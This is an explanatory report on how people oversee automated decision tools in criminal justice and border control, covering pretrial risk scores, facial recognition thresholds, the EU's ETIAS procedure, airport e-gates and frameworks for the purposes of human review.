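# Human roles in automated decision systems used in criminal justice and border control

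## What the tools do and who acts on their output

Courts, police forces, prisons and immigration authorities use automated decision systems, which are software that makes or informs official decisions about people. Some of these systems estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Others compare faces in a street with photographs of wanted people, sort visa applications into streams, or condense the transcript of an asylum interview. The agencies usually say that a person makes the final decision. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, found that Australian and British immigration officials have said this publicly and that developers often build border software on the same understanding. This assurance can cover very different jobs, and how much it means depends on what the software produces and what the person who receives it may then do.

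### Five kinds of output

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court, abscond or break a rule. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, be arrested, or be arrested for a violent offence while on release before trial. Four US states use it statewide, and so do many counties elsewhere. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) is the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. Its *About the Public Safety Assessment* says that the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer and defendant should all see the scores. The scores come with no recommendation to release or detain, and the judge must decide based on the law and all the evidence.

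A match, or hit, is a system's report that a person's face or data may correspond to a record, a watchlist entry or a profile. In live face recognition, a camera films passers-by, software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with a watchlist, and an officer gets an alert when two faces look alike enough. The officer decides whether to approach the person, and then whether to arrest them, question them or do nothing. A correct match often leads to no further action. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), London's log of its live facial recognition operations, lists fifteen alerts in Tooting on 26 March, all correct. Officers made two arrests, recorded one other outcome and took no action on the other twelve. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes officers in Victoria briefly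 questioning a man after an alert and letting him go. The alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, and there was no warrant for his arrest.

Border guards and police at airports receive matches from passenger records, which EU law requires airlines to send to police authorities. Adensamer and Klausner (2021) point out in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* that an automatic hit in such a database can lead to a stop and search.

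Triage is automated sorting that determines who handles a case, how soon and how closely. Until 2020 the UK Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications this way, but a caseworker still granted or refused each one. EIN (2025), an immigration law information service, describes that algorithm and what replaced it.

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases system (IPIC) recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. A caseworker may accept or reject its recommendations.

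The Home Office also has a tool that uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to summarise asylum interview transcripts. The minister Alex Norris said in an answer to Parliament that the official who decides the claim must still read all the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

Schwarzmann (2024), a lawyer who represents migrants, compares British, Canadian and American immigration systems in *The Computer Says So* and prefers to call all such software "automated recommendation-making" because people take part at every stage. The term suits IPIC but suits triage less well, because triage software sorts applications before a caseworker opens them and gives the caseworker no proposal to agree or disagree with.

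### Where a number becomes a category

A statistical model typically produces a probability, such as a 65% chance that a person will reoffend. Officials tend to work with categories such as "high risk", so somebody has to choose the threshold at which "high" begins. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a 20% or a 45% chance should count as a prediction of reoffending, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crime than for other crime. Data can show the consequences of each choice but not how many people a court should supervise or detain needlessly to prevent one offence, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the threshold as a normative question.

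The PSA shows how many such choices can come between a defendant's record and a judge's order. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors covering age, the current charge, past convictions, past jail or prison sentences and past failures to appear. Four factors count towards missing court, seven towards a new arrest and five towards a new violent arrest. Each factor adds points according to how strongly it was associated with that outcome in past cases. Fixed tables then convert the points for missing court and for a new arrest into separate scores from 1 to 6, and the points for a new violent arrest into a yes-or-no "violence flag".

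None of this tells a judge what to order. For that, each county or state draws up a grid that pairs the two scores with a level of supervision. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves it to local policymakers to fill in every box. Two published grids make the point: the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from California, and Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*. Take a defendant who scores 3 for missing court, which both grids equate with an 81% chance of turning up. The supervision level then depends on the new-arrest score:

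| New-arrest score | Calaveras: chance of no arrest | Calaveras: level | Boone: chance of no arrest | Boone: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 1 | 93% | 1 |
| 3 | 78% | 1 | 87% | 2 |
| 4 | 68% | 1 | 78% | 2 |
| 5 | 55% | 2 | 74% | 2 |
| 6 | 47% | 3 | 70% | 3 |

With a new-arrest score of 4, the Calaveras defendant is released with court-date reminders and any conditions required by statute. The Boone defendant must check in with court staff at least twice a month, even though the Boone grid gives better odds of avoiding a new arrest. The results differ because the counties set different thresholds for supervision, not because either made an arithmetic error.

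The percentages also need caution because a county that has just adopted the PSA does not know its own success rates. APPR suggests starting with the rates from the places where researchers built and tested the tool. The grid applies only after the judge has decided on release, and it can be badly wrong in unusual cases. For example, someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low. Many jurisdictions therefore add an instruction to consider closer supervision for certain serious charges, whatever the score.

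Face recognition also has a threshold, which applies to the similarity score the software gives each pair of faces rather than to a probability. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, which is guidance for forces in England and Wales, explains that an alert follows only when the score passes a value the force has set. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested one algorithm at several settings. The laboratory saw no false matches at 0.64 and estimated roughly one for every 6,000 people at 0.6. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches rose further and affected Black people more often than others.

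The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police now use a facial recognition match threshold of 0.64. Essex has used 55 with a different supplier's software, evidently on a different scale. No legal standard sets the threshold, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Under the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), a senior officer in each force decides how many false alerts are acceptable. That may change. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a November announcement, the Home Office promises a specific law, a watchdog and a binding code of practice.

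### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a wrong flag, as when the tool marks a person as high risk who would not have reoffended, or matches a passer-by to somebody else's photograph. A false negative is a failure to flag someone who should have been flagged. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose Calaveras treated only defendants with a new-arrest score of 6 as high risk. By its own printed figures, 47 of every 100 people with that label would not have been arrested again. Extending the label to scores of 4 and 5 would correctly flag more of the people who are later arrested, but it would also wrongly flag 68 of every 100 defendants with a score of 4. These figures count new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes.

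Some of these errors are never recorded. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, nobody learns whether that defendant would have stayed out of trouble, so a false positive can't be identified. False negatives are hidden when police use cameras on the street, because a wanted person who doesn't set off an alert walks past unnoticed. Police can estimate how often that happens only by adding their own staff to the watchlist and sending them through the crowd, a method that the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) describes.

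How far an official should trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of people in the group being checked whom the tool is meant to find. When the base rate is low, even a tool that seldom errs can produce mostly wrong flags, because nearly everyone it checks is someone it should not flag. In Wood Green, north London, on 18 March 2026, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned about 31,360 faces and produced 22 alerts, two of them false. The false alerts were 0.006% of the faces scanned but 9% of the alerts officers had to deal with.

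The College of Policing advises that false alerts should usually stay at or below one per thousand passers-by. At one per thousand, the same Wood Green crowd would have set off about 31 false alerts alongside the 20 true ones, so an officer who believed every alert would have been wrong about most of them.

Two police operations had the same false alert rate but differed greatly in how often their alerts were correct. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate as 0.0003%, over a period in which the force scanned more than three million faces. Nearly all the alerts in the force's log were correct. British Transport Police had the same false alert rate in a pilot at London railway stations, with one false alert from over 330,000 faces scanned. But the pilot produced no correct alerts, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches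 by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement from Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist came through, or perhaps the system missed them; the alert counts are consistent with either.

### How well risk scores predict

Base rates also distort the most obvious measure of a risk tool, the share of its predictions that come true. If fewer than 5% of the people arrested go on to reoffend, a tool that always predicted "no reoffence" would be right more than 95% of the time, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking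 would have an AUC of 1.

For tools that courts use before trial, the figure lies well between the two. In *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed eleven studies of six instruments, including the PSA, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. They call this good to excellent by the standards of the field, but the tools still put between 27% and 36% of such pairs in the wrong order, ignoring ties. Sentencing tools do about as well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite another review whose larger studies found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75.

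AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so even a good AUC does not show a judge where to set the threshold or whether the tool's stated probabilities are accurate. Calibration is the match between those probabilities and actual rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of reoffending will reoffend. Few validation studies report calibration. The Calaveras and Boone grids suggest why it matters, since a new-arrest score of 6 corresponds to a 47% chance of no arrest on one and 70% on the other.

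### Mostly simple formulas

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk tools in use rest on older statistical methods, not on machine learning, in which software determines how to combine the inputs. Calling these tools "AI" therefore gives a misleading picture of how they produce scores. The PSA's points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome. The results are rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up. COMPAS, a well-known commercial rival, seems to behave much like a weighted sum. The only machine-learning tool that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify in use belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board. They offer the plausible explanation that machine learning gains most from rich data such as images, sound and text, while a criminal record can be reduced to a handful of facts. Evidence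 that machine learning predicts crime better than the older methods is mixed.

IPIC appears to be simpler still. In evidence to the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office described it as part of a programme of "business rules" that include or exclude cases under set conditions. The tools that handle rich data, face recognition and the asylum summaries, do use machine learning.

Even a simple formula may not be public. Anyone can look up the PSA's points, but the company behind COMPAS publishes little about how the tool works, and Privacy International spent a year on freedom of information requests before it received some information about IPIC. A judge can see which facts produced a PSA score and can also consider things the formula leaves out, such as the strength of the evidence or the defendant's family and job. This extra knowledge might help the judge improve on the score,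 but judges also respond to a defendant's demeanour and their own tiredness, which might make their decisions worse.

How well a tool performs does not determine how well people decide with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that software can predict more accurately than judges in a direct comparison and still fail to improve their rulings when they receive its output as advice. This raises four questions about the person who receives the advice. How much of the decision does that person still make? What purpose does their presence serve? Does it make decisions more accurate, and when does the law accept it as sufficient? Which features of the system's design determine whether the judgment is really theirs?

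## How much of the decision is left to a person

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for jobs that have little in common. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, mention an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation. They suggest dropping the loop metaphor and asking a causal question instead, namely whether the system would still produce a decision if the person did nothing.

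A person is a human in the loop if no decision would be made unless they acted. A judge who receives a risk score is in the loop, because the score alone neither releases nor detains anyone. A person is a human on the loop if the system would make a decision without them, but they could have stopped or changed it.

An official who must sign off on each decision is in the loop, even if they approve every file unread, because nothing takes effect until they act. A supervisor who watches a system and can step in is on the loop. If the supervisor lets a result pass, watching did not change that result, but it still has some value if the supervisor would have stopped a bad one. If the supervisor steps in, the new outcome depends on a person as much as a judge's order does. The two roles differ when nobody acts, because the system's result then takes effect under a supervisor but not where sign-off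 is required.

### Approval and veto

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a ten-level scale of automation that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores human input. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6 it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more step up in machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the person's role in kind, because the computer no longer needs approval to act.

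The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters when an official has too many cases to read. Suppose software recommends 100 refusals in a day and the official has time to read 60. At level 5, where each refusal needs the official's approval, 40 people are still waiting that evening. At level 6, where a refusal goes out unless the official vetoes it in time, 40 people have received refusals that nobody read. An agency that moves from level 5 to level 6 to clear a backlog can keep the same staff, screens and software, and still describe the official as the person in charge.

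The official at level 5 could also finish the pile by approving the last forty without reading them. Baum and Laux accept this, and they think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a person in the loop who approves everything. Their test covers only what happens when the official does nothing, so it doesn't measure how well the official works.

### When a person on the loop can step in

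Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which a person may intervene. One is during the decision, which means any time before the result takes effect. This includes a supervisor reviewing a batch of results overnight before the agency releases them.

A person may also intervene after the system has decided, for example through a weekly audit. The auditor can change how the system treats later cases, but the audit does not help a traveller the system has already wrongly refused unless the agency reopens old files.

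The third possibility is to intervene in advance, by setting limits on what the system may do. A senior police officer does this when deciding how many false face recognition alerts are acceptable. Baum and Laux count this as involvement only if the person can look at the results and revise the rules, and they call it design if nobody can revisit the choice.

### Airport e-gates

A British e-gate compares a passenger's face with the photograph on the passport chip and opens if they match and no other check raises a problem. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024), a report by the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes the three officer roles at the gates. A roving officer watches the queue for passengers who may need closer attention. A monitoring officer follows the gates on screens and has some power to intervene. A referrals officer deals face to face with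 passengers the gates have not accepted.

The roving and monitoring officers are on the loop, because passengers walk through unless one of these officers stops them. Passengers sent to the referrals desk can go no further until the officer there decides, so that officer is in the loop.

Neal's inspectors visited Heathrow, Luton and Stansted in May 2023 and found that monitoring officers routinely worked past their one-hour limit, some for three times as long. No airport followed the guidance to post two roving officers when ten or more gates were open, and the roving officers on duty spent much of their time managing queues. The gates kept admitting people during these lapses. At Heathrow, referrals desks were also empty for a significant period, which delays passengers but doesn't let anyone in. The visits were short and covered only three airports, so they can't establish how common these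 problems are. The Home Office had accepted the one-hour limit after an inspection in 2021 and marked the matter closed, but officers were still exceeding it in 2023, and the UK government accepted it again in response to Neal.

For most non-EU visitors on short stays, the EU's Entry/Exit System has replaced passport stamps with digital records, including fingerprints and facial images. Under the border rules in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)196* (2017), these visitors may complete their checks at a self-service machine, but a guard must monitor the results and either authorise entry or refer the traveller for further checks. A guard must also supervise the machines and e-gates to detect fraud and abnormal use. Member states may make their own arrangements for EU citizens and others whom the system does not register.

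Under the rules, the guard who authorises entry is in the loop. In practice, the guard's role depends on how the airport has set up the gate. The guard is in the loop if the gate stays shut until the guard releases it, but only on the loop if it opens unless the guard intervenes.

There is pressure to automate more border decisions. IamExpat's *EU border delays hit 5 hours as ETIAS scam sites spread* (2026) reports that airports and airlines blame long queues partly on limited use of automated border control. Using it more would probably shorten the queues and leave guards watching more and deciding less.

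### ETIAS, step by step

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visitors who need no visa, such as Americans and Britons, to obtain permission before they travel to most of Europe. It is not yet running. In October 2026 IamExpat reported that the EU had postponed it until 2027 and had confirmed no launch date. The procedure is already law, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) and the amending *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152* (2021):

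1. The central computer system checks that the form is complete and that the applicant has paid, then opens a file.
2. It compares the applicant's details with EU border, police and asylum databases, with Europol and Interpol data, with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime, and with a set of risk indicators. A partial match with a database record can count as a hit.
3. If there is no hit, and the applicant has not answered yes to a background question such as one about past convictions, the system issues the authorisation itself.
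4. If there is a hit, staff in a Central Unit at Frontex, the EU border agency, have 12 hours to check whether it really fits the applicant. If it was false and no other hit remains, they delete it and the system issues the authorisation.
5. If the hit is genuine, or doubts remain, the file goes to a National Unit in one member state, where an official issues or refuses the authorisation. Watchlist hits go there in any case, and so do applicants who answered yes to a background question.

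The whole process should take no more than 96 hours, unless the official asks for more information or an interview.

Nobody is in the loop unless an application produces a hit. The Central Unit's staff are then in the loop, and so is the national official if the file reaches them. Officials in a second country may be on the loop as well. If that country also supplied data behind the hit, the European Union gives that country's National Unit 60 hours to object and treats silence as a favourable opinion. This is level 6 of the old scale, a veto with a time limit, except that the National Unit can veto the work of other officials as well as a machine's output.

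### Machines approve, people refuse

ETIAS can approve applications automatically but leaves refusals to people. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union expects the vast majority of applicants to be approved automatically, and it rules out any refusal based only on automated processing. E-gates work similarly, since a gate can admit a passenger but must refer doubtful cases to an officer.

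There is a good case for automating approvals but leaving refusals to a person. A wrongful refusal harms the applicant, who then has to appeal. A wrongful approval does not, and a border guard may still catch it, because an ETIAS authorisation gives no automatic right of entry. Automating approvals also leaves officials more time for doubtful applications.

The weakness is that the automated system still determines who faces scrutiny. Only applicants with a hit can be refused at this stage, and they may first have to wait days and send documents.

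Suppose two groups of 10,000 travellers pose the same risk, but the indicators flag 100 people in the first group and 400 in the second. Officials treat every flagged person alike and refuse one in ten, so they refuse 10 people from the first group and 40 from the second. Although a person made every refusal, the fourfold gap comes entirely from the software. The officials would struggle to notice the gap because they never see the applications that the software approved.

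Under the regulation, the indicators must not rest solely on age or sex, or on information that reveals race, religion or political opinion, among other things. The list of forbidden grounds does not include nationality. According to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, the European Commission will define the risks partly from abnormal rates of overstaying and of refusals of entry. This could become circular, because if border guards question some travellers more closely and so refuse more of them, those refusals may help to justify flagging similar travellers later.

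Old or inaccurate data can have the same effect without any profiling. openDemocracy's *Travel authorization in the EU* raises this concern about ETIAS, and it has already happened at British e-gates. Neal found that many referrals concerned old applications for permission to stay in the UK. Some of those passengers had since received permission, but the gates kept diverting them because the Home Office's records were out of date. The officer at the desk can let such a passenger in, but the gates can divert them again on the next trip unless somebody corrects the record.

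### Where the decision begins

Whether a person is in the loop also depends on the process in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but reroutes around traffic by itself. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes too quickly for the driver to intervene.

Whether an official is in the loop for an ETIAS refusal also depends on when the decision is taken to begin. An official is involved once the file reaches the National Unit. If the decision begins when the applicant applies, it also includes an earlier sorting stage that involves no official and determines which applicants can be refused.

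People shaped the sorting in advance. *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, a chapter of the regulation, defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling" that compares applications with the risk indicators. The Central Unit sets those indicators, and it must evaluate and revise them and audit how the rules work in practice. Setting the indicators meets Baum and Laux's condition for involvement in advance, and the audits add involvement afterwards. The staff who write an indicator may affect thousands of applicants without opening any of their files.

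The same division of work between people and software appears in the tools described earlier. Software alone compares the tens of thousands of faces that pass the camera, and a police officer decides whether to stop someone. British and Canadian visa triage divides the work similarly. In each case, an agency can truthfully say that a person makes the final decision, because that statement covers only the last step.

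Every decision follows earlier choices, so any count of its steps has to start somewhere. Police, for example, chose whom to look at long before they had cameras. A reasonable starting point is the first step that treats two people differently. For ETIAS that is the automated comparison, so it would be accurate to say that software selects which applicants are considered for refusal and officials decide every refusal. Whether the law regards that selection as a decision in its own right is a separate question.

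### A signature without a choice

Being necessary to a decision is also different from having discretion, which is an official's legal and practical freedom to choose between outcomes. National officials will be in the loop for every ETIAS refusal, but how much they may choose varies with the reason the file reached them:

| What the official has in front of them | What the official may do |
|---|---|
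| A passport reported stolen in the EU's Schengen Information System | Must refuse |
| An alert in the same database banning the applicant from entry | Must refuse |
| A passport reported stolen in Interpol's database | Assess the risk and decide |
| A past overstay | Assess the risk and decide |
| A match with a risk indicator | Assess the individual; may not decide automatically on the hit |
| An objection from another consulted member state | Must refuse |
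| An objection from Europol | May still approve, with written reasons |

The same stolen passport can therefore leave an official with a choice or without one, depending on which database holds the report.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by how much of the decision they leave to a person. It treats a system as a program that sometimes requires a person to answer a question. A question counts as real only if the program could still produce more than one output after it. The power to halt the program does not count. If there are no real questions, the person is doing "trivial monitoring". If there is one, and the answer is the output, the person performs an "endpoint action". If there may be many, the arrangement is "involved interaction".

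A route planner, for example, might propose a single route that the driver can accept or reject, offer several routes, or ask about the purpose of the journey and then suggest taking the train.

By this measure, an official who handles a past overstay performs an endpoint action. An official who faces a confirmed entry ban has no real decision to make, although a refusal still requires that official. Both officials are in the same position under Baum and Laux's test.

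In the entry-ban case, most of the choice lies with whoever entered the ban and with the Central Unit, which checked that the ban concerned this applicant and not somebody with a similar name. A member state also keeps a narrow power to issue a travel authorisation of limited validity on humanitarian grounds, for reasons of national interest or because of international obligations.

Working conditions may deprive officials of a real choice even where the law leaves them one. The national official usually has what remains of the 96 hours to decide, and a European Commission decision reproduced by Lexaris provides for software to prepare parts of the file according to the type of hit. The official must record a justification for each decision, so a reviewer can at least check whether the reasons concern the applicant or just repeat the hit.

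## What the person is there to do

An ETIAS official must refuse an application when an entry ban against the applicant is confirmed, yet EU law still requires the official to act and to record a reason. Since the official can't change the result, the requirement must have some other purpose. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine purposes that a person might serve in an automated decision system. Their list is illustrative, and one person often serves several purposes at once. Lawmakers who require a person rarely say which purpose they have in mind, even though a person who is there to correct mistakes needs different powers from one who is there to explain a result.

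### Getting the decision right

The most familiar purpose is to correct the system's mistakes. When a face recognition camera raises an alert, an officer compares the passer-by with the watchlist photograph to catch a false match. The officer needs a clear photograph, time to look at it, and the freedom to let the person walk on.

Crootof and colleagues use the example of MIDAS, software that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud, to show what can go wrong without such a check. MIDAS sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor. If they did not reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. Review probably helped, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, and 44% is still a very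 high error rate.

Correction can also mean fitting a general result to unusual facts. American judges do this when they depart from sentencing guidelines because of mitigating facts the guidelines leave out. The judge needs legal freedom to depart, and somebody has to present those facts in court.

Bias is hard to correct one case at a time. Researchers have found that some facial analysis software has higher error rates for Black women than for white men. Crootof and colleagues think such concerns may explain why lawmakers in the EU and Colorado want people to verify matches. But an officer who sees only individual alerts can't tell whether the system makes more errors with one group. Detecting that requires error rates for each group, and fixing it requires authority to change the match threshold or the software, which an officer on the street does not have.

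A person may also serve as a backup, a purpose that Crootof and colleagues call resilience. If an airport's e-gates fail, officers can admit passengers at desks, provided enough of them are on shift and they can access the databases without the gates. They must also still know how to inspect a passport, and people lose skills they no longer practise.

### Answering to the person affected

A prisoner who is refused parole will want to know why, so they can accept the refusal or contest it. Many systems can't provide a satisfying reason. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate as AI's part in them grew, although the source of the data mattered far more. A parole official who explains a refusal doesn't need the power to change the system's result, but must understand how the system reached it, or the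 official can only make up a plausible reason afterwards.

Protecting dignity is a separate purpose, most obviously in sentencing. Some people argue that being sentenced by a machine reduces a defendant to data, so a human judge shows respect simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which the judge protects dignity by doing something useful, such as hearing the defendant's own account. If being human were enough, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with a judge who signs without looking. The weaker version requires the judge to have time to listen and the power to act on what the defendant says. Crootof and colleagues add that dignity and the need for reasons might justify keeping judges central to sentencing even if software became better at predicting reoffending.

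A person can also be the link between the system and the people it affects. A court officer might enter a defendant's record into a risk tool and later explain the score. Crootof and colleagues treat this interface role as a borderline case, because someone who types in facts and reads out results may have no part in the decision. The officer can still affect the score through how accurately they enter the record, and they need somewhere to note facts that don't fit the form.

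Accountability means that somebody answers for the outcome. It is fair to hold an officer responsible for a wrongful arrest after a face recognition match if that officer had the power, information, judgement and time to decide otherwise. But an agency can also blame an officer who had none of these. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for such a person.

### Slowness, jobs and appearances

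Human slowness can be useful in itself. A camera can scan tens of thousands of faces in a day, but officers have to walk up to each person they stop, which limits how many people the police can question. Privacy scholars have argued for years that some of the harm of surveillance comes from its efficiency. A person can slow the process only if it has to wait for them. An official with a time-limited veto can delay each case only until the time runs out.

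Some people are in the loop so that they can keep their jobs, which Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body" role. A border guards' union might defend staffed passport desks for this reason. The guards would serve this purpose just by being there, however well or badly they inspected passports. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but its supporters often present it as a way to catch errors. This obscures the fact that a government worried about errors could demand better software instead.

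A person can also serve as a "stand-in", there to show that an organization has done something about a problem, and perhaps to represent human values in general. For example, a visa office whose sorting software has been criticized might have an official sign off on each result. The official needs no time, information or authority to fill this role. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people currently in the loop are there for this reason, but they have no count to support this.

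### Two additions from bank lending

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) proposes one new role and a wider version of the backup role. It draws on a discussion with 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders, about consumer lending in Germany. In the process it describes, software shows a loan officer a green, yellow or red light. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the application goes to a risk analyst, who decides largely independently.

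Züger and colleagues want the resilience role to include cases in which an analyst takes over even though the system hasn't broken down. British e-gates similarly send passengers to the referrals desk when their cases are doubtful. Whoever receives these cases needs the time and authority to assess them afresh.

Their new role is special case handling, in which staff notice when a case doesn't fit the system and deal with it another way. One bank adviser described a man who had taken severance pay ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily cover the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. An adviser in this position may bypass the software. This goes further than adjusting its result, so the adviser needs permission and a manual procedure. A border official might need the same for a traveller whose two passports spell her name differently.

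These accounts come from bank staff and other experts, and nobody measured whether the exceptions turned out well. Banks also have a commercial reason to make exceptions for good customers whom a bad rule would turn away. An immigration office loses no business when it refuses a deserving applicant, so it may put less effort into finding exceptions.

### A detention decision

An invented case shows how these purposes can conflict. Police arrest a man on a Friday evening, and a risk tool rates him a high risk for missing court because he has missed two hearings. He says he was in hospital both times. A duty officer must decide whether to hold him until a judge is available on Monday.

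The officer has 24 files to get through in an eight-hour shift, or 20 minutes for each. Checking one man's case with the hospital would take two hours, as long as six other files. She may correct a mistake, but six other people will wait longer or get a hastier decision. A delay keeps those six free if the police can't hold them without her approval, but keeps them locked up longer if they are waiting in cells.

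Suppose also that she can detain people on her own authority but needs a supervisor's agreement to release anyone with a high score, and the supervisor has gone home. She signs the detention order. On Monday the judge sees the hospital records and releases the man. The police inquiry names her as the officer who detained him, so she takes the blame for an error she had no power to correct.

Giving her the power to release him would remove that injustice but create a different pressure. Everyone will know it was her decision if she releases him and he disappears, but probably nobody will ever find out if she detains a man who would have come to court, so following the score is safer for her career. Züger and colleagues describe a similar pressure in banks, where staff who fear serious consequences for a single mistake may study a file for longer but be less willing to depart from the recommendation.

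The police could reduce the conflict by giving disputed facts to a separate officer and by judging staff on the checks they made, whatever happened afterwards. They would still have to decide how much delay to accept to prevent one wrongful detention. Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to state what the person is there to do, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the arrangement is working. Here, a law that required only "human review" would leave the decision about delay to the police.

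### Judging the individual case

The man's score would be the same if he had overslept on both days. This suggests an argument for human judgement that does not depend on people being more accurate on average.

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) discusses individual justice, the ideal that officials should assess people on their own qualities and circumstances rather than on generalisations about groups. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought human behaviour was one of the things that nobody could judge rightly in general terms.

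A statistical model represents each person as a set of features and gives the same result to everyone who shares them. The result therefore depends on what happened to earlier people with the same features. Adding features makes this comparison group smaller, but even a very detailed model still generalises from a group. A human decision-maker can ask about something that no one thought to include in the model and consider whether it excuses what happened. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice.

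Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from patterns in whole populations. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that relying too heavily on facts that can be counted changes the nature of the decision. They also warn that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so a human reviewer may not provide the judgement that the decision needs.

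People generalise too. One of the bank advisers whom Züger and colleagues interviewed complained that the credit department would turn down a sound customer because another customer in the same industry had once defaulted. That is a cruder generalisation than most software would make. The argument from individual justice still holds, since it requires only that somebody be able to weigh the particular facts, but it is no reason to trust an official who doesn't try.

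A more serious objection is that discretion leads to different outcomes in similar cases. Crootof and colleagues cite a study of juvenile courts by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. Software with fixed rules would treat two identical files the same way. If officials tailored every decision, the public would lose much of that consistency.

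But whether two cases are alike depends on which facts count. In the risk tool's data, the man who was in hospital and a man who overslept are identical. A judge who releases only the first is responding to a real difference. Binns makes a similar point about two students with the same exam score, one of whom sat the exam in a second language. Deciding whether they are equally able already involves a judgement about what is fair.

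So the objection applies to the football effect but not to the hospital records. Statistics on how often judges depart from the score would not distinguish the two, but written reasons might. Another judge can check a reason like "He was in hospital" and apply it to the next defendant, while no judge would write that the home team had lost. A judge in a bad mood could still write a plausible reason, so written reasons are only a partial safeguard.

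Binns warns that discretion can create inequities of its own if only some people benefit from it. A defendant with a diligent lawyer is more likely to get hospital records in front of a judge. In the German study, a couple on parental leave got a home loan because an employee was willing to process it by hand. Agencies could tell everyone how to ask for individual consideration, though people with good advice would probably still use it more.

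### When the person is a formality

All of this assumes that the official actually considers the case. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person rubber-stamps what the software produces. One of his examples is border searches, where software analyses passenger records and social media data to estimate how likely each traveller is to be a criminal, and police officers then search some of the travellers. The officers may in theory ignore the software, but Wagner argues that in practice they can't, partly because police also use the searches to test whether the software is picking the right people. The officers are personally liable for mistakes, while no comparable rules cover the developers.

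Wagner also quotes a Frontex figure that an EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That average is for travellers in general, and guards may spend longer on those the software has flagged. His claim that officers follow every lead rests on conversations with people who know the field. His account plausibly explains how border searches could become quasi-automated, but it can't establish how often they do.

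Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation: the person has little time, is poorly qualified, carries heavy liability, gets little support, has incomplete information, has to adapt to the system instead of the reverse, or lacks, or hardly ever uses, the authority to disagree. Liability fits awkwardly here because Wagner also thinks that people with more control should accept more of it, so the warning sign is really liability out of proportion to control. Rare disagreement is also ambiguous. All fifteen face recognition alerts in Tooting were correct, so an officer who accepted every match would have been right every time.

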